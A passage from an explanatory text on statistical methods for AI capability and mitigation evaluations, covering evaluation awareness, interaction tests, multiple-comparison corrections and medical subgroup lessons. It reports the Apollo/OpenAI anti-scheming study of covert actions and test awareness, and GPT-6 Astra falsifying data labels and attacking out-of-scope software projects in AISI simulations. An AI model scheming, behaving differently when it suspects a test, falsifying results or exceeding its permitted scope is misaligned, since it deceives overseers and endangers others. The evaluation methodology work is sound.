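A stronger approach is to decide at random which runs contain signs of a test. The developer could give each version of the model ten runs with obvious signs and ten with as few as possible. The runs with few signs would be comparable before and after the mitigation, because the model's behaviour would not determine which runs were in that group. If the model's success rate stayed near 60% in those runs and fell only in the runs with obvious signs, the developer would have good evidence that the mitigation depends on the model recognising tests.

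Such an experiment measures the effect of signs that the model is being tested, which isn't quite the same as the effect of the model believing it. The model may suspect a test in runs with no deliberate signs, or overlook the signs in others. A sentence announcing a test could also change the model's behaviour for other reasons, such as by making the instructions longer or more formal. With ten runs in each group, only a very large effect could be distinguished from chance.

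### The Apollo Research and OpenAI study

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) dealt with this problem. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They measured models' propensity to take these actions, so a model that stopped taking them would not necessarily have lost the ability.

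The researchers used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a set of written principles before it acts, in this case principles against covert action and deception. They tested the models in 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that differed substantially from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

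The models' reasoning often included remarks that they might be under evaluation, and more often after the training. This is the pattern in the invented table, and comparing runs with and without such remarks would have had the weaknesses described above. The researchers therefore edited the reasoning to change whether it expressed awareness of a test. Covert actions became less common when it did and more common when it did not. The researchers concluded that they could not rule out test awareness as part of the reason for the fall in covert actions after training.

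The experiment is good evidence that awareness affects behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of the fall was due to awareness. Suppose the training changed only how often o3 mentioned a test, and that o3 never acted covertly when it did. For the rate of covert action to fall from 13% to 0.4%, at least 97% of the runs after training would have had to mention a test. Stated awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall unless it appeared in nearly every run. Unstated awareness could explain more, and editing the written reasoning may not remove it.

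Apollo met the same problem again in 2026, in a three-day test of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI describes in its system card. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Ten thousand independent runs place Astra's rate in that setting between 0.10% and 0.27%. But across Apollo's test environments, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at its second-highest level of reasoning effort and 51% at the highest. Partly for that reason and partly because the test was so short, Apollo considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about how the model would act elsewhere.

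### Which runs count in the GPT-6 Astra simulations

In September 2026, news outlets and OpenAI's system card gave very different figures for how often GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects it had no permission to touch. All the figures came from AISI tests, which also measure propensity. AISI placed the model in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Other AI models simulated the computer systems, so no real project was at risk, and AISI switched off the filters designed to block such attacks.

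Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2%, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card has 60 cases in 499 runs, or 12%. The figures come from different versions of the test and different sets of scenarios:

| Version of the test | Instructions about scope | Scenarios | Runs with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
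| Earlier, in the system card | Standard | Not stated | 60 of 499 (12.0%) |
| Earlier, in the system card | More explicit | Not stated | 2 of 500 (0.4%) |
| Revised | Standard | Full set | 29.2%, count not stated |
| Revised | Standard | Ten selected | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Revised | More explicit | The same ten | 4 of 49 (8.2%) |

Souly and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times, which should give about 500 runs. They report 29% of "all samples" without a count. The more precise figure, 29.2%, is exactly 146 of 500, and no whole number of cases in 450 runs would round to it, so "all samples" almost certainly includes the ten selected scenarios as well as the other 90. Sol's 6.3% can't come from exactly 500 runs, since 31 cases would be 6.2% and 32 would be 6.4%, so a few of its runs are probably missing from the total.

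Between the two versions, AISI made the simulation more realistic and changed how it detected remarks about realism, and the two reports may define the behaviour slightly differently, so the 12% and 29.2% figures don't show that a model got worse. The revised figure counts attempts to deliver malicious code to an outside project, and AISI notes that some runs used up their budget before reaching that point. A longer test might have produced a higher rate from the same model.

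The ten selected scenarios had produced the most out-of-scope behaviour in early testing, so their 52% rate is not typical of the full set. If the 26 cases are among the 146, the other 90 scenarios had 120 cases in 450 runs, or 27%. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* correctly compares 26 of 50 with 4 of 49, but doesn't mention how AISI chose the scenarios. On these ten scenarios, clearer instructions cut the rate to less than a sixth. Comparing 4 of 49 with the headline 29.2% would understate that effect, because the rate would seem to have fallen only to about a quarter.

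That last comparison is the most informative because AISI set the condition itself, so the model's behaviour did not determine which runs went into which group. AISI kept the scenarios the same and added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The runs come in sets of five from the same scenario, so if the correlation within a scenario is 0.5, each group is worth only about 17 independent runs. Even then, a fall from 52% to 8% would be very unlikely to be chance. The size of the effect elsewhere is less certain, since more explicit instructions in the earlier version cut the rate to about a thirtieth.

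Souly and colleagues are much less sure about the effect of suspicion, which they did not control experimentally. Astra sometimes cited the artificial setting as a reason to go ahead, so recognising a simulation may have raised its attack rate. In the Apollo Research and OpenAI study, however, awareness of a test made misbehaviour less common. Evaluators therefore can't assume that suspecting a test always makes a model look safer than it is, so they can't correct for suspicion by adjusting every rate upwards.

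GPT-5.5 had a rate of 0% in the revised test, but it was tested on fewer scenarios than the newer models. AISI expects the result to be representative but doesn't state the number of runs. If there were 50 independent runs, the 95% upper bound would be 5.8%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3%.

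## Statistical methods for claims about a single condition

After splitting results by condition, a developer may want to say that a mitigation removed a capability in one condition but not in another. In the invented example, the mitigated model succeeded in 0 of 10 runs at the standard step budget and 2 of 10 at the tenfold budget. Saying that the capability was removed only at the standard budget involves three claims: the success rate there is very low, the capability persists at the tenfold budget, and the success rates at the two budgets really differ. The two successes support the second claim, but the ten failures are far too few to establish the first, since they only put the rate below 25.9%. The third claim needs a separate test.

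### Testing whether two conditions differ

Fisher's exact test comparing the two budgets gives a p-value of about 0.47, so the runs don't show that the rates differ. They don't show that the rates are equal either, because the 95% interval for the difference (Newcombe's method) goes from 11 percentage points in favour of the standard budget to 51 in favour of the tenfold one.

Testing the mitigation separately at each budget can make it appear to work at one budget and fail at the other, even though neither test compares the budgets. At the standard budget, the model's successes fell from 6 of 10 runs to 0 of 10 (p = 0.011). At the tenfold budget, they fell from 6 of 10 to 2 of 10 (p = 0.17). The second result is still a 40-point fall in the success rate, but ten runs with the mitigation and ten without are too few to distinguish it from chance.

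The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this mistake in a 2006 article. *The significance of significance testing* (2012) quotes its abstract: "changes in statistical significance are often not themselves statistically significant". This can happen even when the p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives the example of two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Their results are 1.5 standard errors apart, but the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of each estimate, so a test of the difference has a p-value of about 0.28.

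EBCTCG's *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, from a group that pools breast cancer trials, shows how absurd the resulting claims can be. In its hypothetical trial, 22 of 500 treated patients born on odd dates die, compared with 38 of 500 untreated ones, a significant difference. Among patients born on even dates, the figures are 18 and 22, and the difference is not significant. Chance alone would produce a contrast at least this extreme about one time in eight.

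The proper comparison is between the falls at the two budgets, and statisticians call a difference between them an interaction. In the invented example, 14 runs succeeded, 6 at the standard budget and 8 at the tenfold one, and 12 of the 14 came before the mitigation. With those totals fixed, the number of successes at the standard budget before the mitigation can only be 4, 5 or 6. If the mitigation cut the odds of success by the same factor at both budgets, these outcomes have probabilities of 7.8%, 55.7% and 36.5%, so none of them could have been significant. The developer saw 6, the outcome most favourable to the claim that the mitigation worked better at the standard budget.

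### The price of an interaction

Detecting an interaction usually takes many more runs than detecting an overall change. Suppose a developer divides N runs equally between two versions of the model and two conditions, and each run has variance σ². The overall change compares two groups of N/2 runs, and the interaction combines four groups of N/4:

variance of the overall change = 2 × σ² / (N/2) = 4σ²/N

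variance of the interaction = 4 × σ² / (N/4) = 16σ²/N

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large as that of the overall change. Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs, so detecting an interaction as large as the overall change takes four times as many runs as detecting the change itself. An interaction half that size takes sixteen times as many. Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) covers the second case, assuming that the interactions researchers care about are half the size of overall effects.

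The multiplier depends on what "as large" means, as *Is the power to test an interaction effect less than that for a main effect* (2019) points out. Here the interaction is the difference between the two falls, so a mitigation that works in only one condition produces an interaction twice the size of the average fall. In the following hypothetical cases, the average success rate falls from 60% to 30%, which takes about 84 runs in total to detect with 80% power:

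| Fall in one condition | Fall in the other | Interaction | Multiplier | Approximate runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 0 points | 60 points | 1 | 84 |
| 45 points | 15 points | 30 points | 4 | 336 |
| 37.5 points | 22.5 points | 15 points | 16 | 1,344 |

Detecting a mitigation that fails completely in one of two conditions therefore takes fairly few runs if half of them are in that condition, but detecting a partial failure takes many more. If the true rates in the invented example were exactly those observed, 60% before the mitigation and 0% and 20% after it, the developer would need about 126 runs in each of the four groups, or roughly 500 in all. Testing only whether the mitigated model does better with more steps would take about 40 runs at each step budget. That is enough if the developer wants to know where the model is dangerous now and doesn't need to know where the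 mitigation had more effect.

The blog Data Colada makes a similar calculation for psychology. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect in one condition has only a 51% chance of showing that the effect disappears in a second condition, if both conditions have the same number of people per group. If the effect shrinks by 70% instead of disappearing, the study would need to expand from 100 people to 800. The blog speculates that many published interactions come from researchers trying different splits until one works, or from comparing significant with non-significant results.

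### Choosing the clean condition afterwards

Trying different splits works very well when groups are small. Suppose a mitigated model has a true success rate of 10% in every condition, and the developer makes ten runs in each of ten conditions. Any one condition has a 34.9% chance of ten failures, so the developer should expect about 3.5 clean conditions. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.349)^10 = 98.6%

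There is also a 52% chance that at least one condition will have three or more successes. About half the time, the developer will have both a condition with no successes and one with a success rate of 30% or more, and could write a convincing account of why the mitigation works in the first and fails in the second. But a direct comparison of 0 of 10 with 3 of 10 has a p-value of 0.21, even before adjusting for the developer having picked the most different of 45 pairs.

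The usual 95% upper confidence bound assumes that the developer chose the condition before the runs. It doesn't hold for a condition chosen because its record was clean, since in this example at least one of the ten conditions will almost always look clean.

### Corrections for several claims

If a developer wants to make a separate claim about each of ten conditions and limit the chance of any false claim to 5%, the simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of claims. Each condition then has to pass at 0.5%. For a threshold of 10%, the developer needs enough clean runs, n, for 0.9^n to be at most 0.005. That takes 51 runs per condition, or 510 in all, compared with 29 for a single claim. With only ten clean runs in a condition, the correction raises the upper bound from 25.9% to 41.1%.

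Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05/1, stopping at the first one above its limit. If every condition has the same number of clean runs, this saves no runs, because the smallest p-value still can't exceed 0.5%. But the developer could make 51 runs in one condition, 50 in the next, and progressively fewer down to 29 in the last, for a total of 433. This design is fragile, because a success in the condition with 51 runs would make all ten claims fail. The smallest p-value would then be 0.52%, from the condition with 50 runs, which is just above the 0.5% limit.

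A third method, based on work by Simes, compares the largest p-value with 5%, the second largest with 4.5%, and so on down to 0.5%. Once a p-value meets its limit, the method accepts that claim and all the remaining ones. With 29 clean runs in each condition, every p-value is 4.7%, so all ten claims pass. If one condition has a success, the other nine p-values miss the 4.5% limit and no claim passes. With 30 runs per condition, those nine claims would pass. The guarantee is weaker because it limits the average share of accepted claims that are false, rather than the chance of accepting any false claim. An attacker needs only one condition in which the capability survives, so the stricter guarantee seems more appropriate for hazardous capabilities. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include both Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several dangerous capabilities at once.

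Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, show with real data that the choice of correction can change how many results are significant. They examined a programme of home visits and child care for premature and underweight infants at eight sites. Its effect was statistically significant at seven sites without a correction, six with the Simes method and five with Bonferroni.

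Rankings of language models involve the same problem. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper on a software library for comparing models, reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant:

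| Models | Gap | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 points | 0.065 |

Without a correction for multiple comparisons, all three gaps would count as significant, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 in an ordinary test of two proportions. They narrowly miss significance under Holm's method, which requires the smallest of the three p-values to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The other 33 comparisons were so clear that the result would have been the same without them. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so could not compare the models question by question. A paired test would probably have been more sensitive, so some of these gaps may be real.

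Chandrahas insists that the correction cover every comparison made, including unreported ones. This matters more than the choice between Bonferroni and Holm, because readers cannot make any correction if a developer tests ten conditions and mentions only one.

Some statisticians reject multiple testing corrections for claims about individual conditions. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) calls it a fallacy to use error rates for a whole family of tests to draw conclusions about individual hypotheses. This argument is persuasive when the developer named one condition in advance. If customers can use only the standard budget, 29 clean runs there support a claim about that budget, and testing nine other conditions doesn't make those runs less informative. The argument is much less persuasive when the developer chose which condition to write about based on the results.

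### One claim about every condition

A developer may instead want to claim that the success rate is below 10% in every one of the ten conditions. This joint claim needs only 29 clean runs per condition and, unlike ten separate claims, no correction for multiple comparisons. Statisticians call the method an intersection-union test.

If the claim is false, at least one condition has a success rate of 10% or more. The developer makes the claim only if all ten conditions pass, including that one. That condition has at most a 4.7% chance of 29 failures in a row, so the chance of a false claim is at most 4.7%, whatever happens in the other nine.

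Separate claims need more runs because each must remain valid even if other conditions fail. With 51 runs per condition, a developer who sees successes in three conditions can still make the claim about the other seven. With 29 per condition, a single success in any condition rules out the joint claim, and the developer can't then make separate claims about the conditions that happened to pass.

| Claim at a threshold of 10% | Clean runs per condition | Total runs | If one condition has a success |
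|---|---|---|---|
| One condition, named in advance | 29 | 29 | The claim fails if it is that condition |
| Ten separate claims, Bonferroni | 51 | 510 | The other nine claims stand |
| Ten separate claims, Holm | 29 to 51 | 433 | Some or all of the other claims may fail |
| Every condition is below 10% | 29 | 290 | The whole claim fails |

The joint test protects the public well but often rejects good mitigations. It requires zero successes in 290 runs, so a model with a true success rate of 1% in every condition would pass only 5.4% of the time. Allowing up to two successes in 61 runs per condition raises that chance to about 79% but requires 610 runs.

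With fewer runs, the same reasoning gives a bound on the worst condition. Ten clean runs in each of ten conditions support the claim that every rate is below 25.9%. In the invented example, the highest 95% upper bound is 50.7%, for the tenfold budget, so the developer can claim only that neither rate is above 50.7%.

### What medicine learned from subgroups

Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether a treatment works for some patients and not others. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988) reports the most famous cautionary example, a trial called ISIS-2 that enrolled 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks. Over five weeks, 9.4% of patients given aspirin died of vascular causes, compared with 11.8% of those given dummy tablets. When the researchers split the patients by star sign, aspirin appeared to increase the odds of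 death by 9% for those born under Gemini or Libra, while it reduced them by 28% for all the others.

An interaction test would not have caught this. The two effects are about three standard errors apart, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.003. The flaw is that the researchers chose the two signs after seeing the results, which they did to make a point. Multiplying the p-value by 66, the number of ways to choose two signs out of twelve, gives about 0.2. EBCTCG describes a similar result from an earlier trial, ISIS-1, of the heart drug atenolol. The reduction in deaths was significant only for patients born under Leo over the first two days, and only for those born under Scorpio over the first eight.

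ISIS-2 also contains a more believable subgroup result. Streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug, cut the odds of death by 35% in patients treated within four hours of the onset of pain and by 16% in those treated after five to twelve hours. The researchers had named this comparison in their protocol and had a biological reason to expect the difference, and an analysis of six trials found a similar pattern.

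The ISIS-2 researchers warned that a lack of evidence of benefit in one subgroup is not good evidence of no benefit, and recommended relying more on the overall result. This advice suited the risks they faced. They estimated that giving streptokinase to patients it couldn't help might cause one or two unnecessary deaths per thousand, while withholding both streptokinase and aspirin from patients they could help might lead to about 50 avoidable deaths per thousand. With a hazardous capability, the dangerous mistake is to assume that a mitigation works everywhere. Developers should be as sceptical as the researchers were about differences between small groups, but they have less reason to assume that a mitigation that works on average also works in a group that seems to be an exception.

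In 2020, a group of methodologists turned this experience into a checklist called ICEMAN. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, reviewed 150 publications and reduced 36 possible criteria to five core questions for a single trial. They can also be applied to the claim that the mitigation in the invented example works less well at the tenfold budget:

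| ICEMAN question | Answer for the invented example |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | Only if the developer wrote down beforehand that more steps would help |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | Partly, since AISI found tasks that models solved only with more tokens, though it was not testing a mitigation |
| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | No |
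| Did the researchers test few conditions, or allow for the number? | Yes, if the budget was the only condition |
| If the condition is a matter of degree, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Partly, since the developer set both budgets but tried only two |

The answers feed into an overall rating of how likely the difference is to be real, from below 25% to above 75%. The invented claim would probably rate low. ICEMAN uses three p-value thresholds (0.05, 0.01 and 0.005) instead of one, and gives the p-value no more weight than any other item. A very low p-value alone therefore doesn't make a claim credible, as the star signs show.

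Schandelmaier and colleagues designed the checklist for claims that a difference exists, and say that claims of no difference would require other criteria. The checklist also may not apply to conditions that emerge only after the treatment, such as a model's stated suspicion of a test. They acknowledge that their thresholds are arbitrary and doubt that enough replications will ever exist to check the ratings, because medical researchers rarely repeat subgroup analyses. AI developers can repeat a test much more easily, so they have less excuse for publishing a difference without trying to reproduce it.

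### Errors of sign and size

A statistically significant difference between small groups can also be greatly exaggerated or have the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend estimating the risk of these errors, called Type M (magnitude) and Type S (sign), for any study. For normally distributed results, they found that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs when it is below 10%.

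Their main example is a survey of almost 3,000 people that seemed to show that attractive parents are more likely to have daughters. The reported difference was 8 percentage points, but other research suggests that such differences are rarely more than 1 point. If the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the difference eightfold on average.

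By the same calculation, a study with 80% power to detect an overall effect would detect an interaction half that size only about 11% of the time, and the significant estimates of the interaction would be about 3.5 times too large on average.

With ten runs per condition, the errors are larger. Suppose the mitigated model's true success rates are 10% at the standard budget and 20% at the tenfold budget. Fisher's test would find a significant difference only about 1% of the time, and the observed difference would then be at least 50 points, five times the true difference of 10 points. A developer who ignored significance and only compared the number of successes would rank the two budgets correctly 62% of the time. The standard budget would have more successes 16% of the time, and the two would tie in the rest.

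Lakens et al. (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, see only limited uses for these measures. They prefer to report the critical effect size (the smallest observed difference that could have been significant) or an estimate adjusted for the exaggeration. They also recommend testing whether an effect exceeds a chosen minimum, which makes more sense than testing whether it differs from zero, since nobody believes the difference is exactly zero. For small capability tests, the two sides largely agree in practice. Reporting that only a difference of at least 50 points could have been significant would warn readers about the exaggeration without requiring a guess at the true difference.

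### Whether partial pooling can replace corrections

Gelman and colleagues think that most corrections address the wrong problem. Bonferroni leaves each estimate where it is and widens its interval. Partial pooling moves the estimates towards each other, which makes false differences less likely in the first place. If σ is the standard error of each condition's estimate and τ is the spread of the true rates, pooling multiplies the z-score of a difference (its size in standard errors) by

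1 / √(1 + σ²/τ²)

For ten runs at a success rate of 10%, σ is about 9.5 percentage points. If the true rates typically differ from their average by 5 points, the multiplier is 0.47, so a raw difference of two standard errors shrinks to less than one. The formula assumes normal distributions, so it is only a rough guide for success rates near zero.

Gelman and colleagues tested the idea in 1,000 simulations of a coaching programme at eight schools whose true effects differed only slightly. Unpooled estimates produced at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With pooling, the figures were 5% and 89%. When the true effects differed more, pooled estimates still had the right sign more often (96% against 86%) but produced fewer significant differences, so pooling also makes real differences harder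 to confirm.

Luettgau and colleagues apply the argument to AI evaluations, saying that hierarchical models need no correction because they estimate all the parameters at once. But estimating everything at once gives almost no protection if the prior allows very large differences between conditions, because τ is then large and the multiplier is close to 1. In the invented example, which has only two conditions, the protection would come mostly from the prior.

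Correlated conditions cause another problem. Suppose five of ten conditions ran on a server that often crashed, and the scorer counted crashes as failures. The scores will form two distinct clusters, so a model that treats the ten conditions as independent will estimate large variation between conditions and pool very little. The server's effect will then look like a difference in how well the mitigation works. Adding a term for the server would fix this, but only if the analyst knows about the problem and can separate the server's effect from that of the conditions.

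Selective reporting is harder to fix. If the true success rate is 10% in all ten conditions and the developer reports only the five with the fewest successes, those five will average about 1.7 successes in 50 runs, or 3.3%. Pooling will pull every estimate towards this average, which is far too low. A model can correct for the missing conditions only if the analyst knows how many there were and how the developer chose which to report.

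Gelman and colleagues count 20 comparisons that the researcher could have made in the survey of attractive parents. They accept that a conventional correction may be reasonable there because the true differences are close to zero. The survey's p-value of 0.015 would not pass the corrected limit of 0.0025. Partial pooling can replace corrections when there are many comparable conditions and the developer reports them all. In a small test with two or three conditions, the developer should show both the pooled and separate results.

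### A procedure for 40 runs

A developer who can afford only 40 runs can avoid many of these problems by using different runs to find a pattern and to test it. The following hypothetical plan is for the same task and budgets as in the invented example, but starts from scratch:

| Purpose | Version of the model | Condition | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the task works | Before mitigation | Standard budget | 3 |
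| Look for a surviving ability | After mitigation | Tenfold budget | 8 |
| Test the claim | After mitigation | Standard budget | 29 |

1. **Name the conditions.** Before the first run, the developer writes down the conditions, the threshold of 10%, how to score crashes and cheating, and the exact claim to test.
2. **Explore.** If the unmitigated model succeeds 60% of the time, three runs have a 94% chance of showing that the task can be solved. If the mitigated model succeeds 20% of the time at the tenfold budget, eight runs have an 83% chance of showing that the ability survives. The developer reads the transcripts and repairs any faults in the set-up before continuing.
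3. **Confirm with fresh runs.** The developer chooses one condition for the claim and makes 29 new runs there. The exploratory results may influence this choice, because none of those runs count towards the test. If all 29 fail, the success rate in that condition is below 10% with 95% confidence, and no correction is necessary for a single claim.
4. **Report every cell.** The developer publishes the runs and successes for each version and condition, with exploratory and confirmatory runs shown separately, including conditions that were tried and abandoned.

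If two of the eight exploratory runs at the tenfold budget succeed and all 29 confirmatory runs at the standard budget fail, the developer can say that the model can still do the task at the larger budget and that its success rate at the standard one is below 10%. This is the closest that 40 runs are likely to come to showing that the mitigation removed the capability at one budget but not the other. It still doesn't prove that the success rates differ, since Fisher's test on 2 of 8 and 0 of 29 gives a p-value of 0.084. With three successes in the eight runs, the p-value would be 0.014.

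If one of the 29 confirmatory runs succeeds, the claim fails and the upper bound rises to 15.3%. If the developer then does another 29 runs, the analysis has to include both sets.

The exploratory runs leave fewer runs for tightening the bound in any one condition. Forty clean runs in a single condition would lower the upper bound on the rate there to 7.2%, but would give no information about the others. If the developer cares equally about both budgets, 20 clean runs at each would support the claim that both rates are below 13.9%.
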